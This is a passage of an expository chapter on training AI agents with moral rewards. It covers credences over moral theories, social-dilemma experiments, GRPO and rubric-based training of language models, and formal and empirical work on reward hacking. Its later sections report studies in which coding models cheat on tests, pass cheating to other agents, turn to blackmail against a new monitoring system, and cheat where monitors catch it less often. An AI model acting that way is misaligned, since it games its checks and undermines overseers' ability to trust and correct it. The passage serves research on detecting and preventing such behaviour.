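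Using different credences for different actions can lead the robot to reject an option that every theory prefers. Szabo and Modgil give an example with two forms of utilitarianism, both of which favour the insulin room:

| | Insulin room: credence | Insulin room: score | Patient's room: credence | Patient's room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
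| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the patient. Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At Berkeley, for example, women once had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall. The comparison is doubtful because admission rates have a natural zero and these scores may not. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but it changes the totals to 4 and 3, so the robot saves the insulin instead. The method therefore needs the theories to share a zero point as well as a unit.

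Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use a language model to produce a common scale for five moral outlooks: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. For each outlook, the model assigns a probability that each available action is best. The method then merges the five sets of probabilities into one reward, using a technique for combining sensor readings. An outlook that conflicts with the others gets less weight. This makes sense for sensors because they all measure the same thing, so one that disagrees with the rest is probably faulty. But a moral outlook that disagrees with the other four may be the only one that accounts for what is wrong with an action.

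The result also depends on how well the model's probabilities reflect real doubt. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note in *Dropouts in Confidence* that people are often very unsure about moral dilemmas, whereas language models tend to be overconfident. A probability of 0.9 from the model may therefore be a poor measure of how strongly a moral outlook supports the action.

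## Training language models on moral rewards

A language model can be the agent as well as the judge. Its action is then the text it writes, such as a piece of advice or the name of one of two options, and a program or a second model assigns that text a reward. In most of the experiments, the state is a written dilemma and the episode ends when the model answers, so the discount factor has little effect.

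A Q-learning agent starts with a table of zeros, but a language model already has moral views from its training text, and the reward only adjusts them. Designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the original model, so that it can still write coherently. The model's initial views don't guarantee good behaviour. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had language model agents play games in which the moral choice reduced the agent's payoff, and they often failed to make that choice even when the prompt explained the moral stakes.

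### Built-in moral rewards in social dilemmas

The work on language models grew out of experiments with much simpler agents. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi had pairs of Q-learning agents play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

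A selfish agent learned from its own points. The moral agents learned from a built-in reward instead, where r₁ is the agent's own payoff and r₂ the other player's:

| Agent | Reward for each round | Behaviour towards other moral agents |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | r₁ + r₂ | Always cooperates |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 | Always cooperates |
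| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Always cooperates |
| Equality | 1 − (higher payoff − lower payoff) / (r₁ + r₂) | Exploits the other three in 15–20% of runs |

After 10,000 rounds, the selfish agent always defected. It exploited the first three moral agents in all 100 runs, while the equality agent protected itself by defecting too.

The utilitarian agent's behaviour follows from its formula. The joint payoff is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does, so cooperating adds a point even against a player who always defects. The deontological agent also cooperates with defectors, but this doesn't follow from its formula. After the other player has defected, both moves earn the agent 0 and leave it equally well off later, so it could have retaliated without breaking its norm. It probably cooperates because of the way the program breaks ties.

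The equality reward is 1 when both players cooperate but also when both defect, since they are then equally badly off. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs, although with much longer training they slowly learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues also tried an agent that gave equal weight to equality and kindness, each scaled from 0 to 1. It behaved just like the kindness agent, because cooperating earned it 0.5 for kindness and lost it at most 0.3 for equality.

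### The same rewards for a language model

In a later paper, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the utilitarian and deontological rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about two billion parameters. They argue that values learned from human feedback remain implicit, whereas anyone can read a reward formula.

The prompt contained a table of payoffs and both players' last moves. It called the actions "action1" and "action2" and never named the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model couldn't repeat what it had read about the game. Each player received 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 4 and the other player 0. The penalty for defecting against a cooperator was 3 points. Any output other than the two action names received −6, but in about one in six early runs the model never produced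 a valid move and training failed.

The opponent played tit for tat, which means copying the other player's last move. The model learned the following over 1,000 training episodes:

| Reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defects |
| Deontological penalty | Almost never defects against a cooperator, and generally cooperates |
| Joint payoff | Cooperates |
| Own payoff plus deontological penalty | Cooperates and defects equally often, but avoids defecting against a cooperator |

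The last result follows from the weighted sum. Defecting always gains the model one point, so the penalty of 3 prevents it only after the opponent has cooperated. The prompt also asked for the highest-scoring action, so the moral rewards in effect trained the model to disregard part of its instructions.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four games they had not trained on, with new names for the actions. The joint payoffs show how the games differ:

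| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games. The utilitarian model almost always cooperated in every game, including defective coordination, where both players are better off defecting. Against the test opponent, which moved at random, always cooperating in that game gives an average joint payoff of 1, compared with 4 for always defecting.

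The utilitarian formula was right, but training on the prisoner's dilemma couldn't teach the model the difference between maximising welfare and always cooperating. Cooperating always raises the joint payoff in that game, so both strategies earn the same reward. This was also true of all three games in the 2023 experiments.

The models partly learned to choose particular action names, whatever the actions meant. When the researchers kept the original names but swapped their meanings, the selfishly trained model seemed very moral and the morally trained ones seemed worse, because each kept choosing the name it had learned. When the prompt described an everyday situation, such as cleaning the house with a flatmate or waiting for the flatmate to do it alone, the models' choices were closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction of their training. The rule a model had learned was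 therefore not transparent, even though the reward was, as Tennant and colleagues wanted.

*Pedagogical Games* reports that training a language model on moral rewards in purely numerical games reduced its harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings by up to 35%. This worked with repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pool, but not with two-player games of reciprocity. The game's difficulty also had to suit the model's abilities. Designers therefore need to choose both the training game and the reward carefully.

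### How GRPO compares answers

Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a variant of it. An older method, which Tennant and colleagues used, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, set out the steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to one prompt.
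2. A judge or a program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The adjustment aims to increase

average of min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − λD

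where ρᵢ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping removes any incentive to push that ratio beyond 1 + ε for a good answer, or below 1 − ε for a bad one, in a single update. D is the divergence from the original model, and λ sets how strongly the algorithm penalises it.

Suppose a language model directs the medicine robot. Three of its four answers send the robot along the corridor, and one sends it through the private room. If the rewards are 0 and −1, the advantages are 0.58 for each corridor answer and −1.73 for the private-room answer. A penalty of 100 instead of 1 gives the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. The size of the penalty therefore has no effect when all permissible actions get one reward and all forbidden actions get another. It does have an effect if the designer also rewards quick delivery.

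An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, so a forbidden answer can have a positive advantage if the others are worse. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, as *RePO* (2025) points out. This is harmless when all four are permissible, but it also happens when all four are forbidden.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages are larger for prompts whose answers vary little in reward. When a moral reward has several parts, this can turn a minor part into the main one.

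### Training a model to follow one moral theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used GRPO to train a model to decide as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist would. They started with 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma under each theory and picked an option. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. Killing him is labeled as the utilitarian choice, and refusing as the choice under the other two theories.

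The theories disagreed on 171 of the dilemmas. An and Du trained on 119 of these and tested on another 50. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, for each theory, with four answers per prompt and 150 training steps. The reward had two parts:

- **Decision:** 3 for the option that fits the theory, −1 for the other option and −3 if the answer is unclear.
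- **Keywords:** 0.3 for each word from a list associated with the theory, up to a total of 2.

These are the best scores that each copy reached on the test dilemmas:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as a utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as a deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
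| Trained as a virtue ethicist | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

The last row repeats the first because training only lowered the virtue score. The deontological score peaked at step 75 and then fell, while the utilitarian score was highest at the end. An and Du picked the best point in training by its score on the test dilemmas, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

For each theory, An and Du calculate s, the share of the theory's options that the model chose, then convert the three shares into scores that add up to 1, each proportional to exp(s/τ). A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian option in 96% of cases. With τ at 1, even a model with a share of 1 for one theory and 0 for the others would score only 0.576, so τ must be smaller, which exaggerates the differences between the shares. If τ were 0.1, a score of 0.964 against 0.022 would require a lead of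 only 38 percentage points. The shift towards utilitarianism is still clear, but the scores may overstate how complete it is.

An and Du explain the failure with virtue ethics by arguing that the model already leaned that way, so further training had little to add. This is plausible under GRPO, because the decision reward provides no training signal when all four answers already choose the virtuous option. But it doesn't explain why the score fell, since the lack of a signal would have left it unchanged.

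The keyword bonus may be part of the reason. Suppose all four answers choose the right option and one contains an extra keyword. The rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 3.3, and the standard formula gives the last answer an advantage of 1.73. That is as large as the disadvantage of a wrong decision in a group where the other three are right. If a model already decides as the labels require, training would then only teach it to use more keywords.

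The keyword bonus can reward empty talk when all four decisions in a group are wrong, because GRPO then reinforces the wrong answer with the most keywords. An and Du argue that the bonus can't do this, since a wrong decision with every keyword earns 1 and a right decision with none earns 3, but that comparison applies only when a group contains both right and wrong decisions.

The experiment shows that brief training can move a model towards a chosen theory on dilemmas it hasn't seen. But the model learns Claude's reading of that theory. A utilitarian who thinks that killing wounded prisoners leads to worse wars would reject the label for the soldier, and the reward cannot reflect this objection.

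### Written principles and scoring rubrics

A designer can describe a good answer in ordinary language and have a model apply the description, instead of labelling dilemmas one by one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a model compare answers using a list of written principles, then used those comparisons for training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) taught models to reason about written safety rules before answering. In 2026, researchers at Peking University, Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind applied the idea to moral reasoning.

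Zhang and colleagues used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with scoring rubrics by human experts. A rubric lists the things that a good answer should do, such as considering everyone affected, and some that it should avoid, such as giving harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight w, and a judge decides whether the answer meets it (j = 1) or not (j = 0). The reward lies between −1 and 1:

r = (sum of w·j over positive criteria) / (sum of their weights) − (sum of |w|·j over negative criteria) / (sum of their weights, ignoring the sign)

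Suppose the positive criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an answer meets the first two, earning 5/6, or 0.83. If it also meets the only negative criterion, the reward drops to −0.17, whether that criterion has a weight of −1 or −10, because its weight cancels out. If the rubric's writer adds a second negative criterion with the same weight, the first one subtracts only 0.5 and the same answer earns 0.33. Rubric writers therefore set the size of the penalties partly by how many negative criteria they list, probably without meaning to.

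GPT-5, the usual judge for these rubrics, was too expensive to use throughout training. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model to imitate it. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on everyday dilemmas but only 69% of the time on those that ask for reasoning under a particular moral theory. Training raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, considerably:

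| Method | Everyday dilemmas | Reasoning under a given theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| FlowRL, which aims for a variety of good answers | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The researchers had expected variety to help, since moral questions often have several defensible answers. It gave no clear advantage, and high-scoring answers to moral dilemmas resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to mathematical problems did. This similarity may be due more to the rubrics than to ethics. An answer scores well by covering the considerations a rubric lists, so high-scoring answers will tend to cover the same ones.

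A rubric can also reward thorough discussion over a permissible choice. An answer could discuss the patient's need and the resident's privacy thoroughly and then recommend sending the robot through the private room. Unless a criterion rules out that route, this answer would receive a higher reward than a one-line answer that chose the corridor.

Rubrics remove one part of the specification problem, because nobody has to define "harm" or "privacy" in terms of states and actions. A model can apply the ordinary words to situations the rubric's writer never imagined. But somebody still has to choose the criteria and their weights, and a judge has to interpret them.

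Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of MoReBench's human rubrics broke the dataset's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, even though the models' answers hadn't changed. If the original rubrics had been used in training, many answers that deserved reward would not have received it.

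Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics themselves. Rubrics by three leading models covered 84–89% of the content of the human rubrics, although the same models' ordinary answers met only 68–72% of it. In a comparison of 100 dilemmas, considerations found only in a model's rubric outnumbered those found only in the human one by 2.26 to 1. A model could therefore do much of the writing, but the extra considerations don't necessarily make a rubric better, and somebody would have to decide which of them deserve any weight.

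### A model that judges its own arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind went further and replaced the rubric for each dilemma with one general list of 15 aspects of a good argument. The model applied this list to its own answers. The researchers hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well.

They took conflicts between two duties from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 conflicts, 156 passed. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, argued each one from five ethical perspectives, which made 780 prompts. Training on a prompt worked as follows:

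1. The model wrote eight arguments.
2. It compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. The algorithm turned the results into a strength score for each argument and subtracted a penalty for length.
4. It reinforced arguments that scored above the average of the other seven, without dividing by the standard deviation.

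The judge wasn't obviously bad. On arguments written by people, it agreed with human ratings in 78.5% of the pairs where it had a stable preference, though it had none in a third of pairs. The researchers then compared the model before and after training on tests it hadn't trained on:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
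| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, even when both parties tell it | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgement didn't improve, and on the fables it got slightly worse. The training reward helps explain why. Of the style features the researchers measured, the reward was most strongly associated with words such as "must" and "should", and the model came to use them much more. The solver could confirm that two duties conflicted but couldn't determine which mattered more, so nothing in the training checked the model's verdicts.

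De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict does so the easiest way, by accepting the premises in the prompt. They trained only one size of model, and each version only once, but two variants of the method showed the same split between consistency and judgement. Putting four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt produced the gain in consistency without training. The model then changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases and sided with the storyteller in 26.8%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0%.

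## Why a high moral reward can go with wrong behaviour, and how to test for it

Training can raise an agent's moral reward without improving its behaviour, as happened with the model that judged its own arguments. Suppose the medicine robot is penalised when a sensor detects it opening the door of the private room. The sensor doesn't detect the robot going in through a door somebody else has opened, so the robot isn't penalised for this, even though it isn't permitted. This error in the reward does no harm while the robot keeps to the corridor. But if the robot discovers that it can follow a nurse in without a penalty, it exploits the error. Researchers call this reward hacking.

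A better sensor would fix this, but another problem could remain. Suppose every private room in the training building has a blue door, and the robot learns to avoid blue doors instead of private rooms. The reward is correct and the robot never incurs a penalty in training, but it will walk into private rooms in a building with white doors.

### When a higher reward can mean worse behaviour

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare the reward that the agent learns from, called the proxy, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if the agent could follow two policies π and π′ such that

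J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then earns more reward but makes the behaviour worse. If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true one.

A permissibility reward is itself a proxy if some forbidden acts are worse than others:

| Policy | True moral value | Permissibility reward |
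|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Knock, then walk through the private room | −1 | −1 |
| Burst in on the resident | −5 | −1 |
| Choose at random between the corridor and bursting in | −2.5 | −0.5 |

If only the first three policies are available, the permissibility reward is the same for two policies with different true values, but it is never higher for a worse policy than for a better one. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a simplification. Adding the random policy makes the pair of rewards hackable, because this policy gets a higher permissibility reward than knocking but has a lower true value. A robot that is still learning does act partly at random, even though nobody would design one to follow the random policy.

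This example illustrates a general theorem. If the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. The same condition applies when we consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only those that are almost free of randomness.

The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment, because there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A useful simplification always exists if no two policies have the same true return, but may not exist otherwise. The designer also can't choose freely which differences to ignore. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that each possible ranking of the four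 deterministic policies allowed only one particular pair to be treated as equal.

Even an unhackable reward can permit wrongdoing. Skalse and colleagues' example of a robot that cleans three rooms also works for duties. Suppose a care robot has three equally important duties, each of which it either fulfils or doesn't: respecting privacy, keeping promises and reporting medication errors. If the reward counts only the first two, it is unhackable, because the robot can never earn more by fulfilling fewer duties. But the robot can earn the maximum without ever reporting an error. If the reward counts only privacy, it is hackable, because a robot that fulfils just that duty earns more than one that fulfils both of the others.

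Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A pair of reward functions can be hackable because of a policy that training would never find, so a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker test that compares only the best policy under the proxy with a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

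### Reward hacking in language models

The clearest evidence of reward hacking in language models comes from programming. An agent typically earns its reward by passing tests, but the goal is a working program, and researchers can check separately whether the program works. *SpecBench* (2026) measures hacking as the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead builds known loopholes into games, so a program can detect when an agent uses them.

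In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a check for changes to the test files as ways to detect reward hacking. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only a little. They observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Training can make cheating much more common. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. On one set of separate test tasks, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating began around the time the true reward stopped rising or started to fall. This suggests that a model may start cheating when it can no longer improve honestly, although the timing alone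 doesn't prove it.

Telling the model not to cheat isn't enough. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with a reward that the models could obtain by cheating. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it.

Cheating could also pass from one agent to another. Hu and colleagues took models that had not had this training and gave them ten programs written by a cheating agent as references for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Most of the open models almost never copied the cheating, but some may have been unable to.

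Moral rewards are harder to check independently than rewards for working code. A hidden test can show that a program doesn't work, but to show that a judge wrongly approved an intrusion, someone has to assess the same act by another method.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in narrow subjects caused this effect. The effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training.

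Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking has the same effect, and Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague to gain influence.

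Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, and the five trained models ended with misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36. It did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't learned to. Misconduct therefore seems to depend on the meaning the model attached to cheating as well as on the cheating itself. However, Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.

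They also tried to convey the same message before the reward training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than without the documents. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will affect it.

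These findings make a misstated moral reward more worrying for language models. If a judge wrongly approves some privacy violations, training a model on its verdicts could affect the model's other moral behaviour as well as its respect for privacy. There is less reason to expect this in a Q-learning robot, which has no existing associations between intrusion and other wrongs.

### Fair behaviour that happens to pay

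Testing an agent's moral behaviour requires a standard other than its reward. Haas (2020), in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, proposes gridworlds, simple environments made of squares, in which an agent learns to trade profit against fair dealing. The trade-off comes from behavioural economics. In the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in that field, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If it is rejected, neither player gets anything.

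Haas aims for an agent that can pass the Moral Turing Test, meaning that its moral behaviour or answers are indistinguishable from a person's. This gives a clear standard for success, but people's behaviour isn't always permissible, and matching it in one game doesn't show why the agent behaves as it does. Suppose the agent offers a share of 10 coins to a second player, who rejects any offer below 4. An agent rewarded only for profit will offer 4, which looks reasonably fair. If the second player can no longer refuse, the same agent will offer nothing, while an agent whose reward gives enough weight to fairness will still share.

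### Raising the cost of doing right

The same idea applies to the medicine robot, which needs a larger penalty when the corridor is longer. With a penalty of 4, a robot that has learned to adapt to different buildings will take a corridor of seven steps but not one of eight. Testing only a six-step corridor would not reveal the change at eight steps.

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) built a test of this kind with two simulated agents that gather fruit. The tall agent can reach fruit on trees and shrubs and can eat any of it. The short agent can reach only shrubs and can digest only yellow fruit. To help, the tall agent has to pick a yellow fruit that the short one has tried and failed to get, then drop it for the short one to eat.

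To help, the tall agent has to cross a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit, and the wider the desert, the longer it goes without eating. The agents trained with deserts up to 15 squares wide and then faced deserts up to 20 squares wide, including widths they hadn't met before.

The tall agent's reward was

r_tall − β max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0)

where r_tall is the reward from its own fruit, and r̃_tall and r̃_short are running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The agent loses reward when it gets ahead of its partner, and β determines how much. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents:

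| Agent | β | Helping as the desert widened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | Consistently more than B |
| B | 0.5 | Less than A, but more than C |
| C | 0.25 | None once the cost increased |

This ranking is expected, because a larger β in the formula increases the penalty for inequality. The test would be more informative for an agent whose motives nobody had specified.

An agent may also persist because it is inflexible. If it crosses the desert out of habit, it would keep doing so even with nobody to help. Mao and colleagues therefore require a second test, in which the agent should respond normally to rising costs when the behaviour has no moral significance. They hadn't run this test, and they say no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition is possible without it. They suspect their tall agents would behave the same if the short agent were absent.

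### Scoring agents against ranked norms

The fruit-gathering test covers only one kind of good behaviour. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on conflicts between norms, using 98 versions of the trolley problem on a grid. The agent's task is to reach a goal square. It can move, pull levers that divert trolleys and, in some versions, push people, animals or robots onto the track.

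Each norm i gets a score Mᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well the agent follows it. A "morality chain" ranks the norms, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher one has the weight

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

In this formula, β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that counts as significant, usually 0.01. At that value, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would have a weight of 20,200. A significant improvement on a higher norm therefore always counts for more than any improvement on the norms below it.

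In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. With a score of 1 minus the number of deaths divided by 5 for minimising harm, the formula gives:

| Action | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising harm ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 0.997 | 0.403 |
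| Push the person | 0.004 | 0.796 |

If avoiding personal harm ranks first, pulling the lever is best. But an agent that lets all five people die scores only 0.002 less than one that saves two of them. An agent can therefore fail completely on a lower-ranked norm and still get a nearly perfect overall score, so testers also need to check the score for each norm.

Rosen and colleagues compared random behaviour with four learning methods. Three use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first learns only from the task reward, the second subtracts a weighted moral cost from that reward, and the third, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts the weight during training to keep the cost below a limit. The fourth method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), is also designed to keep the cost below a limit, but applies that limit as a constraint on each policy update.

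The chains combine two approaches with or without a norm of self-preservation. The "utility" chains minimise harm to humans, then animals, then robots. The "dual-process" chains do the same, but for each group, they put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing the total number harmed. Averaging the published scores over the scenarios for each chain gives:

| Chain | Random | PPO, task only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO, moral cost subtracted |
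|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Utility, self-preservation | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Dual-process | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Dual-process, self-preservation | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Agents trained only on the task scored worse than agents acting at random, perhaps because an agent that heads straight for its goal never touches the levers. PPO-Lagrangian also did worse than random behaviour on average, although it had access to the moral cost. In one scenario, random behaviour scored 0.955 and CPO only 0.849, so a high score means little unless it is compared with the score for random behaviour.

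Subtracting the moral cost worked best in every published scenario. This is good evidence that a penalty can teach an agent to follow ranked norms, at least in small grids. But the cost used the same norms and weights as the final score, so the agent trained on almost exactly what the test measured. If the ranking of norms were wrong, this agent would still score highest. The strict ranking also can't represent dilemmas in which two norms are equally strong, as Rosen and colleagues acknowledge.

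### Rewarding a disposition instead of an act

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) draw on virtue ethics to argue that researchers should aim to give agents stable dispositions, such as honesty and fairness, that last when incentives, partners or circumstances change. They think that fixed rules often fail in ambiguous or changing situations and don't give an agent lasting habits. They also think that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to exploit it.

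To measure this, they define a trait score T as the average of a signal X over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes. X lies between 0 and 1 and might record whether each statement is honest. The retention ratio is

ρ = T after the change / T before the change

Suppose researchers measure how often three agents keep their promises, then make breaking them profitable:

| Agent | Before | After | Retention ratio |
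|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Opportunistic | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Always unreliable | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The ratio distinguishes the first two agents, which looked the same before the change. But the worst agent has the highest ratio, so the ratio is meaningful only alongside the trait score. An agent can also score well by avoiding difficult situations. If X records whether the medicine robot has stayed out of private rooms, a robot that never moves gets a perfect score before and after any change.

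A more basic reply to Ghasemi and Crowley is that X is also a number assigned to behaviour, and somebody has to define it. An agent trained on an honesty signal can learn to satisfy the signal without being honest. Using X only as a test reduces this risk, but designers who repeatedly choose the agents with the best scores may still select ones that happen to exploit the measure.

Ghasemi and Crowley suggest, among other things, penalising an agent for departing from a template of virtuous behaviour. The designer must then choose the template and the weight of the penalty, and so still has to decide how much task performance to give up for virtue. They ask whether every such method ends up reducing ethics to a single reward, and suggest that this may be a limitation of standard reinforcement learning.

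Still, rewarding traits can have broad benefits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good response. The new model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It also resisted later harmful training better.

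In another version, the conversations were only about health. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, this model scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 0.136 for the ordinary model. It is hard to explain this difference as exploitation of the training criteria, because those concerned health conversations. But a score of 0.400 still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

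Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when later rewards directly oppose a model's earlier character training. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. Halfway through this second stage, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model that hadn't been trained on the constitution. By the end, the two rates were about the same.

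The character training did have some lasting effect. When separate training rewarded cheating on programming tasks, models with the constitution still learned to cheat on them, but they cheated only about half as often as the model without it on a different set of text-based tasks. Also rewarding them during that training for following the constitution in ordinary conversation didn't reduce their cheating on the programming tasks.

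The models trained to answer harmful requests also seemed to retain their rules. When a model with the constitution gave a harmful answer, its reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply in 92% of cases, for example because a weapon was small, compared with 34% for the model without the constitution. Such arguments could alert a person or program that reads the reasoning. But after the training that rewarded cheating, monitoring programs caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with the constitution on one of the two programming tests, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to detect.

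## Blocking forbidden actions instead of penalising them

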